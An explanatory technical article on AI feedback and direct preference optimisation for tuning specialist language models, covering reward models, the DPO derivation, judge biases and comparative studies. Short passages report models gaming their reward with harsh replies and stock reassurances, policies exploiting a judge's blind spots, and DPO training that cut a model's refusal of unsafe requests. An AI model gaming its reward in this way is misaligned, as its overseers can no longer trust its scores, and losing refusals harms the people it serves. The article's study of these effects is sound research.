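# AI feedback and direct preference optimisation for tuning domain-specialised language models

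## What AI feedback and direct preference optimisation are

AI feedback and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two techniques for adjusting a large language model after its main training. AI feedback is data produced by an AI model, which scores answers or picks the better of two in place of a person. DPO is a training method that uses pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It does not need the separate scoring model that older methods require. Developers use both techniques to turn a general assistant into one for medicine, radiology, finance, law or programming. They often use the two together, but either works without the other.

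### The stages of training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust the model on a vast body of text until it predicts the next token well. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to a question about the capital of France with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy. To specialise a model, developers sometimes continue pretraining it on text from the field, such as journal articles or company filings, with the same objective.

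The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. The loss is still next-token prediction, but it is usually computed only on the answer's tokens. If the examples cover many kinds of request, SFT yields an instruction-tuned model, one that does what a user asks. Many specialist projects start from an instruction-tuned model built by others and run a further round of SFT on questions from the field.

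Preference tuning comes next, and its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for the SFT stage and then ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers. Finally, the language model answered 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning shifted it towards answers that scored well.

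Later recipes have more stages. For Tülu 3, an open model that Lambert helped to build, the team used about a million SFT examples, about a million preference pairs, and then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards, which a rule or test can compute, for example by checking the final answer to a maths problem. By 2026 some developers had added a separate stage for specialisation. They train experts for different domains, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to match them all. Lambert counts nine such experts behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra.

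### What a comparison adds to an example

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks what to take for a headache. Here are two possible answers.

- Preferred: "Avoid ibuprofen, because together with warfarin it raises your risk of serious bleeding. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice, but tell your warfarin clinic if you need it for more than a few days. Get emergency help if the headache is sudden and severe, or if it follows a blow to the head."
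- Rejected: "Ibuprofen works well for headaches. Take 400 mg with food, up to three times a day."

The rejected answer is fluent and would be acceptable for most people who are not on warfarin. SFT on the preferred answer raises that answer's probability token by token, so "usually" counts for as much as "avoid", and nothing in the data marks the ibuprofen answer as a mistake. A preference pair adds that information. Lambert draws a similar distinction, describing SFT as a per-token update towards one specific response, and preference tuning as working on whole responses, indicating which is better and including examples of what to avoid.

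SFT may still be able to teach the warning. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) note in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that imitation can teach factual reliability or safety if the training answers contain enough of it, although it doesn't optimise those qualities directly. A few thousand good answers about drug interactions might be enough without any comparisons. Whether the preference stage is worth adding is therefore an empirical question, and the answer will depend on how good the SFT data were.

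Lambert calls preference tuning largely a matter of style, with a smaller gain in capability, though he rejects the stronger claim that everything after pretraining is superficial. He gives the example of a question about sleeping better. An early model replies with one sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no caffeine in the evening and a dark room. A modern one returns lists under headings, with more advice and a suggestion to see a clinician if the problem persists. Somebody who prefers the second answer may be rewarding the added content, the layout, or both, and the label doesn't record which. This matters a good deal in medicine, because a longer and warmer answer can contain the same error as a short one.

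### From human to AI preferences

Human comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts the data budgets for RLHF in the order of $100,000 to $1 million, more than most open projects can afford, and comparing answers in a specialist field requires specialists. The obvious substitute is another model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the term "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). They wanted to train a harmless assistant without any human labels identifying harmful answers.

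The researchers began with an assistant trained with RLHF only to be helpful. They gave it prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, then instructed it to criticise each reply against a written principle and rewrite it. Each step used a principle drawn at random from a set of 16. SFT on the rewritten replies produced the starting model for the second stage. This model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model received both as a multiple-choice question together with a principle, for instance to choose what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The probabilities that the feedback model gave to options A and B became the preference label. The researchers then trained a reward model on 182,831 of these AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, and ran reinforcement learning as in RLHF.

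Crowdworkers rated the resulting model as more harmless than a model trained on human labels for harm. The comparison was not entirely even, because these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer a reasoned refusal to an evasive one, whereas the earlier workers who produced the human labels simply chose the less harmful answer. Bai and colleagues suspect that those labels rewarded evasion. They also found that too much training on AI feedback produced overly harsh replies and stock reassurances, which raised the score without improving the answer.

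### Two separate choices

A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes what AI feedback changes. Let $x$ be a prompt and $y_1$, $y_2$ two answers. RLHF learns from the probability that a person prefers the first answer, $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. RLAIF uses $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ instead. This substitution does not determine which algorithm then uses the preferences. Preferences can also come from sources other than a person or an AI judge. For example, an automatic metric can rank two radiology reports by their overlap with a radiologist's report, or the researcher may already know that one answer is wrong.

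| Source of the preferences | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| People | RLHF, as in Ouyang and colleagues | Pairs that people have labelled |
| An AI judge | RLAIF in the original sense, as in Bai and colleagues | AI-labelled pairs, often also called RLAIF |
| An automatic metric | The metric's score is the reward | The metric ranks sampled answers, and a higher and a lower one form a pair |
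| A known right or wrong answer | A verifiable reward, for example 1 for right and 0 for wrong | A right answer paired with a known wrong one, with no judge |

The names in use do not follow this grid. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) uses "RLAIF" throughout for DPO on pairs labelled by GPT-4 or Claude. The survey of earlier work in *Self-Judge* (2024) also lists under AI feedback a method in which a model scores answers and DPO then trains on pairs of them. Even within reinforcement learning, "RLAIF" covers more than one procedure. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) includes a variant that drops the reward model and uses the judge's scores directly as rewards.

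Many studies with "DPO" in the title use no AI judge. The researchers may pair a doctor's answer with a weak model's answer and label the doctor's as better without comparing the two. This is a cheap and often sensible way to get pairs, but the model may learn to distinguish a doctor's prose from a weak model's, which is easier than learning to distinguish good medicine from bad. Such a study can't count as evidence for or against AI feedback.

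### Teacher, judge and evaluator

A strong model can serve as a teacher, judge or evaluator. The teacher writes the answers that SFT uses as targets. The judge compares or scores answers during preference tuning. The evaluator grades the finished model, usually by win rate, the share of prompts on which it prefers that model's answer to a comparison answer. Sharma and colleagues use the same division but call the judge a "critic". The judge need not be stronger than the model being trained. Lee and colleagues improved on an SFT baseline even when the judge was the same checkpoint they then trained.

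When the same model labels the training preferences and grades the results, training moves the new model towards the labels that model produces, and the test then measures how closely the new model matches them. Quality may also have improved, but the win rate can't separate the two effects. Sharma and colleagues deliberately used one model for both tasks, with the same prompt template for labelling and grading. They argued that AI feedback improves models less than people think, so a test biased in its favour suited their purpose.

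A subtler problem arises when the same model is both teacher and evaluator. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Preference Leakage*. They trained one copy of a small model, Mistral 7B, on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, then had both large models compare the two students. Their leakage score is how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two evaluators, as a fraction of that average. The score was 23.6%. A student whose two win rates averaged 50% would therefore win about 62% of comparisons judged by its own teacher and about 38% of those judged by the other model.

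With DPO the score fell to 5.2%, or roughly 53% against 47% in the same illustration. The initial SFT data in that experiment were human-written and the large models only labelled pairs, so the figure measures only the effect of overlap between judge and evaluator. It comes from one pair of large models and two benchmarks of general questions, so it offers limited reassurance. Leakage was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but still 8.9% when the evaluator was a different model from the same series as the teacher. Mathematical questions showed the least bias, and open-ended ones such as writing showed more. In a further test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut one score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so much of the bias seems to come from style. This is a problem for fields in which answers are long free text and no single answer is correct.

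When one model fills all three roles, these effects combine, and a rise in win rate has at least three possible explanations: better answers, imitation of the evaluator's style, and training on the evaluator's preferences. The simplest way to tell these explanations apart is to use a different evaluator, preferably a qualified person.

### The baselines a fair test needs

The choice of baseline can affect the size of a measured gain as much as the choice of evaluator. Five baselines matter when testing whether AI feedback has improved a specialist model.

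- The untuned model, which here means the model as it was before the domain tuning, with a decent prompt. The largest InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against plain GPT-3 of the same size, but 71% when Ouyang and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt with worked examples.
- SFT on the same data, with the same prompts and with the preferred answers as targets. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of the comparisons from the effect of seeing more material from the field. InstructGPT won about 73% against its supervised baseline, though that baseline had learned from the contractors' demonstrations and not from the preferred answers.
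- SFT on the judge's own answers. If GPT-4 is available to label pairs, it is also available to write answers, and Sharma and colleagues point out that labelling may even cost more, since the judge has to read two answers each time. They added this baseline because popular SFT datasets came from GPT-3.5 while the preference labels came from the stronger GPT-4, so an apparent gain from feedback could simply reflect the arrival of a better model. The baseline needs an independent evaluator more than any other, because the leakage that Li and colleagues measured was much larger for SFT than for DPO.
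- Human preferences on the same prompts, from people qualified in the field, and with the same training algorithm. The labellers and the final graders should also work to the same instructions, which was not so in the Constitutional AI comparison.
- Verifiable rewards, where they exist. Exam questions have answer keys, and code either passes its tests or fails them. If a rule of this kind produces the same gain, the AI judge was unnecessary. The rule covers only what it can check, however, and no answer key settles how strongly to warn the patient on warfarin.

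## How preferences become a training update

To collect AI feedback, a developer takes prompts from the target domain and samples two or more answers to each. The answers differ because a language model picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The judge receives the prompt, the answers and a description of what a good answer looks like, and returns either a verdict ("A" or "B") or a score for each answer.

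### Position bias

Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports a test of three judges on pairs of summaries from the SummEval benchmark, with each pair shown in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order for 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second for 794 of these, and whichever came first for only one. GPT-4o-mini was order-dependent on 329 pairs and chose the second summary both times for 273 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was order-dependent on only 142 pairs and favoured the second summary less strongly. Small judges can be worse. *LCES* (2025), a study of automated essay scoring, reports that Mistral 7B changed its verdict on 51.4% of one set of essay pairs when the researchers reversed the order, about the same rate as if it had chosen at random.

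Developers usually correct for bias from answer order by asking the judge twice, with the answers swapped, and counting a disagreement as a tie. According to *From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of AI judges, researchers also commonly do this when generating preferences for training. If the judge returns probabilities, the developer can average them instead. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 60% chance of being better when A comes second, and 30% when A comes first. The average is 45%, a slight preference for B. *JudgeLM* (2023) objects that asking twice doubles the computation and leaves the judge as biased as before, and proposes training the judge on both orders of every pair.

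Swapping the order of the answers can't produce a preference where the judge has none, so a judge that always picks the second answer yields only ties. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias is strongest when the answers are close in quality. Two samples from the same specialist model often will be, so the developer may lose many of the pairs. Swapping also does nothing about biases that don't depend on the order, such as a preference for longer text.

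### From verdicts to pairs

A verdict gives a preference pair immediately, but with scores the developer has to decide which answers to pair. For open-ended requests, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. For maths problems, where a program checks the result, they paired a random correct answer with a random incorrect one and skipped prompts where all the answers were correct or all were incorrect. For *OffSeeker* (2026), a system that carries out research tasks, the developers paired each of the top two attempts at a task with each of the bottom two, which gives four pairs, and dropped pairs with tied scores. Reinforcement learning can use the scores directly, but pairing discards the size of the difference, so scores of 9 and 2 produce the same kind of label as 9 and 8.

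The source of the answers also matters. On-policy pairs are sampled from the model being trained or a recent copy of it, while off-policy pairs come from anywhere else. *DCRM* (2025) sorts common preference datasets this way, and in many of them the two answers come either from one other model or from two different sources. *DPO-Shift* (2025) describes UltraFeedback, a popular dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 selected the preferred and rejected answers. Such a dataset is cheap because any number of developers can reuse it.

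The drawback is that an off-policy pair may compare two answers the model would never give, which teaches it little about its own mistakes. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) cites earlier evidence that this mismatch harms DPO more than it harms reinforcement learning, but also warns that relying too heavily on on-policy pairs can make training unstable. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024) found in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* that DPO is more sensitive to poor answers in the data than reward-model RLHF is. They argue that the worst case is a poor answer marked as preferred, because DPO raises its probability. They therefore discard a pair whenever a reward model scores the policy's own answer above the preferred one. A set of pairs good enough for one model may thus contain little of use for a stronger one.

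### The reward model

The reinforcement-learning route starts by turning preferences into a score $r(x,y)$ for any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, links the two:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change these chances, because they depend only on the difference between scores, a property that DPO relies on.

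The formula assumes that all the verdicts reflect a single scale, which is doubtful if a cardiologist and a general practitioner want different things from an answer. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call the assumption unreasonable for data pooled across raters, though they, like nearly everyone else, use it for most of their own analysis.

The reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with an added layer that outputs one number. Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

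$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores the rejected answer 1 point higher. Minimising this loss means choosing the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable.

### Reward minus a penalty

The developer then looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

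$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as it was under the reference has its reward reduced by about 0.3 points. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the scores are unreliable.

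Ordinary gradient descent can't maximise this directly, because the policy produces its answers by sampling discrete tokens. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the policy writes answers and the reward model scores them. A separate value network estimates from a partly written answer how much reward to expect. The advantage $A$ is the actual result minus this estimate, and PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely. To keep the steps small, it maximises $\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)A\big)$, where $\rho$ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective for a token with a positive advantage stops increasing once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. PPO needs a lot of memory because, as *RLHF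 Workflow* (2024) points out, it keeps the policy, the value network, the reward model and the reference model loaded at once.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) doesn't use a value network. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the advantage of each is its score minus the group's average. Scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 average 0.6, so the advantages are 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update doesn't identify which sentence earned the score. If all the scores are equal, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only on fresh samples, because the proof that PPO can reuse slightly outdated ones relies on per-token advantages and doesn't extend to GRPO's advantages for whole answers.

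### Deriving the DPO loss

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same objective and shows that its solution makes the reward model and reinforcement learning unnecessary. The derivation has four steps.

1. **Find the best policy.** Divide the objective by $\beta$, so that the task is to maximise the average of $r(x,y)/\beta - \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers. Now define

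$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$, the partition function, is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the average equals $\log Z(x) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice is $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is the reference model with every answer reweighted by its reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that scores 0.2 above another gains a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4, relative to it.

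2. **Solve for the reward.** Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

3. **Take the difference.** The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same term $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels.

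4. **Train the policy as if it were the reward model.** Put the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$ and insert the difference into the reward-model loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The quantity $\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ is the policy's implicit reward, and the difference in implicit reward between the two answers is the margin. Rafailov and colleagues proved that any reward function can be written in this form, up to a term that depends only on the prompt and so affects neither the preferences nor the best policy. DPO and RLHF therefore have the same ideal solution, but with limited data and imperfect training they can produce different policies.

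The gradient of the loss shows what an update does. One step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_l) - \hat{r}(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\Big]$$

The term in brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front is large for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows, so training focuses on the mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

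The DPO loss includes only the answers in the preference pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that a DPO step raises the probability of an answer that wins more often in the data than the current policy implies, and that an answer absent from the pairs receives no preference signal. The probability of an absent answer still changes in a real network, because all answers share the same weights and their probabilities must add up to one.

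### A worked example, and likelihood displacement

A language model's probability for a whole answer is tiny, so its logarithm is easier to work with. In an example with a single preference pair and $\beta = 0.1$, the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −48. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693.

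| | Log-probability of preferred answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −45 | −48 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | −42 | −50 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Outcome B | −47 | −55 | 0.5 | 0.474 |

In outcome A, the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 3 and that of the rejected answer falls by 2. The margin is 0.1 × (3 + 2) = 0.5, and the loss, $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, is about 0.474. The preferred answer is now about 20 times as likely as before training. In outcome B, the log-probabilities fall by 2 and 7 respectively, so the margin is 0.1 × (−2 + 7) = 0.5. The loss is the same because it depends only on the difference between the two changes, but the preferred answer is now about one-seventh as likely as before training, and the rejected answer about 1/1,100 as likely.

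*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". The lost probability must go to other answers. This is harmless if they are paraphrases of the preferred answer, but they may also mean the opposite. In one experiment, the researchers used DPO to train small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

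The researchers explain this by the similarity between the network's internal representations of the two answers in such a pair. The update pushes along the difference between these representations, so whatever "No" and "Never" have in common largely cancels, and what remains may point towards neither answer. The researchers built a similarity score on this idea and used it to remove the most similar pairs, which prevented the loss of refusals better than adding an SFT term to the training objective did.

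Training on pairs of very similar answers can lower the probability of the preferred answer. This is a problem for specialist fields, where very informative pairs can also be very similar, such as two prescriptions that differ only in dose. Such pairs may not always do harm, though. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no substantial fall in the probability of preferred answers when they trained on fresh samples from the policy, and adding an SFT term did not help. A developer can easily check for a fall by tracking the preferred answers' log-probabilities as well as the loss during training. *DPO-Shift* reports the same fall on test data, so it is also useful to track these probabilities on a held-out set of pairs.

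The value of $\beta$ also matters, because a low value only weakly penalises the model for moving away from the reference. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), the task was to turn a spoken-style request into audio settings in a strict format. DPO with a low $\beta$ lost the format on unfamiliar requests, while GRPO kept to it every time, even with no penalty for moving away from the reference. The comparison somewhat favours GRPO, because its reward included an explicit deduction for format errors, while the DPO pairs didn't penalise such errors in answers outside the dataset. A very high $\beta$ could hold the model so close to its starting point that it didn't learn the structure.

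### Offline and online training

DPO keeps two models loaded, the policy and the reference, while PPO keeps four. The developer doesn't train a separate reward model or sample answers during training, and the judge can finish its work before training begins. The drawback of this offline training is that nothing scores the new answers the policy gives as it changes. In online training, the policy keeps writing new answers, and a judge, a reward model or a rule keeps scoring them.

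PPO and GRPO are normally online, but DPO can be online or offline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the online version, which samples several answers from the current policy, scores them with a reward model, pairs the best with the worst, applies the DPO loss, and repeats with fresh answers. This is less simple than offline DPO because it needs a reward model, though it still doesn't need a value network. Semi-online versions update the copy of the model that generates the answers only periodically.

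Most comparisons from 2023 and 2024 favoured online methods. In some of them, the online method used a reward model trained on far more preference data than the offline method had, so the result is unsurprising. More recent work controls the comparison better. Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several methods on the same sets of prompts. One set of runs used maths problems with checkable answers, and another used ordinary user requests, with responses scored by a reward model.

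| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, new copy every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

The win rates come from a GPT-4 evaluator and are corrected for length. On both tasks, moving from offline to semi-online DPO made more difference than choosing between online DPO and GRPO. A developer who wants fresh answers can therefore get most of the benefit without updating the sampling copy of the model at every step. The methods used the same prompts, but the online runs obtained new scores throughout, so the feedback was not equal. The results are useful to a developer who can score new answers cheaply, but they don't settle what to do with a fixed set of labels.

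Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared offline DPO with iterative DPO, a semi-online method, in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They chose one reward model to stand for the true preferences, labelled pairs of answers with it, and gave both methods only those pairs. Offline DPO trained on the pairs directly. Iterative DPO first trained its own reward model on them, then used that model to label new answers in three rounds. In tests with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, offline DPO reached an average win rate of 63.3% after 0.92 hours of training, and iterative DPO reached 72.7% after 2.67 hours.

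A reward model trained on preference pairs can't contain more information than the pairs do, and Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions the online and offline routes lead to the same solution. Yet in their own experiments on summaries, with the same data and starting checkpoint, online DPO did better. Their preferred explanation is that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, so a reward model can learn to do it from limited data and then narrow the search for a policy. Measurements by Zhang and colleagues fit this explanation. Their separate reward model picked out the best and worst of a set of new answers more accurately than the DPO policy's implicit reward did. When they trained both on randomly flipped labels, the DPO policy memorised the labels completely, while the reward model could not. There may be more than one cause, however. *Understanding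 the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a case in which standard RLHF and offline DPO end up equally good and online DPO beats both.

The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), a single-author preprint, compared methods on school maths problems using Qwen 2.5 models and identical code. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method from the GRPO family scored 58.0%, SFT 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. At 0.5 billion, DPO was slightly ahead of the online method. On harder maths problems, the spread between all the methods shrank to about half a percentage point. Much of the difference on the easier problems may reflect whether the model wrote its answer in the expected format. At 7 billion parameters, DPO scored 83.9% and SFT 76.4%, but Li did not test an online method at that size. In a separate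 test of 20 DPO-style losses, including KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) and ORPO (which merges SFT with the preference loss), none was significantly better than plain DPO.

All of this assumes that the judge is right most of the time. Zhang and colleagues repeated their experiment with some of the labels flipped at random. With 30% flipped, iterative DPO still led offline DPO by 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, which is barely better than chance, it fell to 11.3%, against 37.6% for offline DPO, because each round trained the policy on judgements from a reward model that had learned almost nothing correct. An AI judge in a specialist field is unlikely to be wrong that often, but its errors won't be random. A judge that consistently misses drug interactions will miss them in every round, and online training gives the policy more opportunities to exploit that weakness.

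## General-purpose assistants: AI feedback against human feedback and against a stronger teacher

Two early studies of general-purpose assistants raised questions that every specialised project still has to answer. In 2023, Lee and colleagues at Google tested whether an AI judge could replace human labellers. In February 2024, Sharma and colleagues at Stanford University and the Toyota Research Institute tested whether a developer with a good AI judge would get better results by having it write the training answers instead. The models in both studies are now out of date, so the designs and arguments matter more than the scores.

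### AI labels in place of human labels

Lee and colleagues used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in conversations, and replying harmlessly in conversations. The conversations came from datasets published by Anthropic. Human preferences already existed for all three tasks, with about 92,000 comparisons of summaries and more than 40,000 for each kind of dialogue. The researchers could therefore train one reward model on the human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs. The policy was PaLM 2 Extra Small, and the judge was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model from the same family.

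For summaries, labelling took two steps. The judge first received a post, two summaries and instructions like those for human raters, and wrote an explanation of which summary was better in coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The researchers then added this explanation to the prompt, asked for the preferred summary, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens "1" and "2". They swapped the order of the summaries, repeated the process and averaged the results. Worked examples did not help on this task. With a prompt that skipped the explanation step, adding eight examples lowered the judge's agreement with human labels from 77.4% to 69.8%.

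With the best prompts, the judge agreed with people on 78.0% of the pairs for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compare the summary figure with the 73–77% agreement among that dataset's human annotators. The comparison probably favours the judge, because they tested it only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident. Agreement also depended on the judge's size. PaLM 2 Extra Small agreed with people on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, when guessing would give 50%.

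After reinforcement learning, human raters ranked the models' answers to about 2,000 prompts, with three raters per prompt. Both kinds of feedback had made the answers longer, so the researchers also estimated win rates at equal length.

| Win rate according to human raters | Summaries | Summaries at equal length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
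| Human feedback against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

For the third task, raters judged each reply separately and rated 88% of replies harmless after AI feedback, 76% after human feedback and 64% after SFT alone. AI labels did at least as well as human ones, at less than a tenth of the cost by the researchers' estimate. But length accounts for more than half of the lead over SFT on summaries. On another dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of feedback meaningfully improved on SFT once the researchers corrected for length.

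The reward model trained on AI labels predicted human preferences less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3% on summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% on helpful replies), yet the finished models were equally good. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), a review, suggests one possible reason. It repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and calls AI feedback the opposite. Random disagreements among human labellers largely average out over tens of thousands of pairs, while an AI judge's consistent errors do not. Those errors apparently did little harm on Reddit posts and everyday conversation, but they could do far more in a field where the judge lacks expertise. Lee and colleagues urge extreme caution in medicine, law and employment, where they regard trained human experts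 as the gold standard.

Mixing AI and human labels did no better in their experiment than using human labels alone. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions newer work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, with a proof that the method can recover human preferences.

Lee and colleagues left out an important baseline for summarisation, a model fine-tuned on summaries written by PaLM 2 Large, which supplied the AI labels. Their SFT model learned instead from the human-written summaries that came with the Reddit posts. These were poor targets, since raters preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries to them 79% of the time, and PaLM 2 Large could probably have written better ones. The experiment shows that AI labels can replace human labels on these tasks, but it does not show whether labelling was the best use of the larger model.

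### The stronger-teacher objection

Sharma and colleagues supplied the missing baseline for general chat. They tested DPO, and three of them had also worked on the original DPO paper.

1. They took about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The answers in it came from GPT-3.5.
2. They ran SFT on 10% of the prompts, using a teacher's answers. A test with Llama 7B had shown that SFT on all the prompts brought little further improvement.
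3. For each remaining prompt, they paired the teacher's answer with one from the newly tuned model, and had GPT-4 or Claude choose the better one. Developers more often pair two answers from the tuned model, but that gave worse results here.
4. They trained the tuned model on these pairs with DPO.
5. They measured its win rate on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, against answers from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The model that had labelled the pairs was also the evaluator.

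They did this with base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral, Yi and DeepSeek. They compared each result with two SFT baselines trained on all the prompts, one with GPT-3.5's answers and one with the judge's.

With GPT-3.5 as the teacher, AI feedback added more than 10 points of win rate over SFT alone for every base model except Llama 7B, which gained much less from GPT-4's feedback. But SFT alone on answers from the model that gave the feedback, whether GPT-4 or Claude, matched or beat the whole pipeline for every base model. When GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the teacher in the pipeline, the feedback stage added little or nothing beyond SFT on GPT-4's answers.

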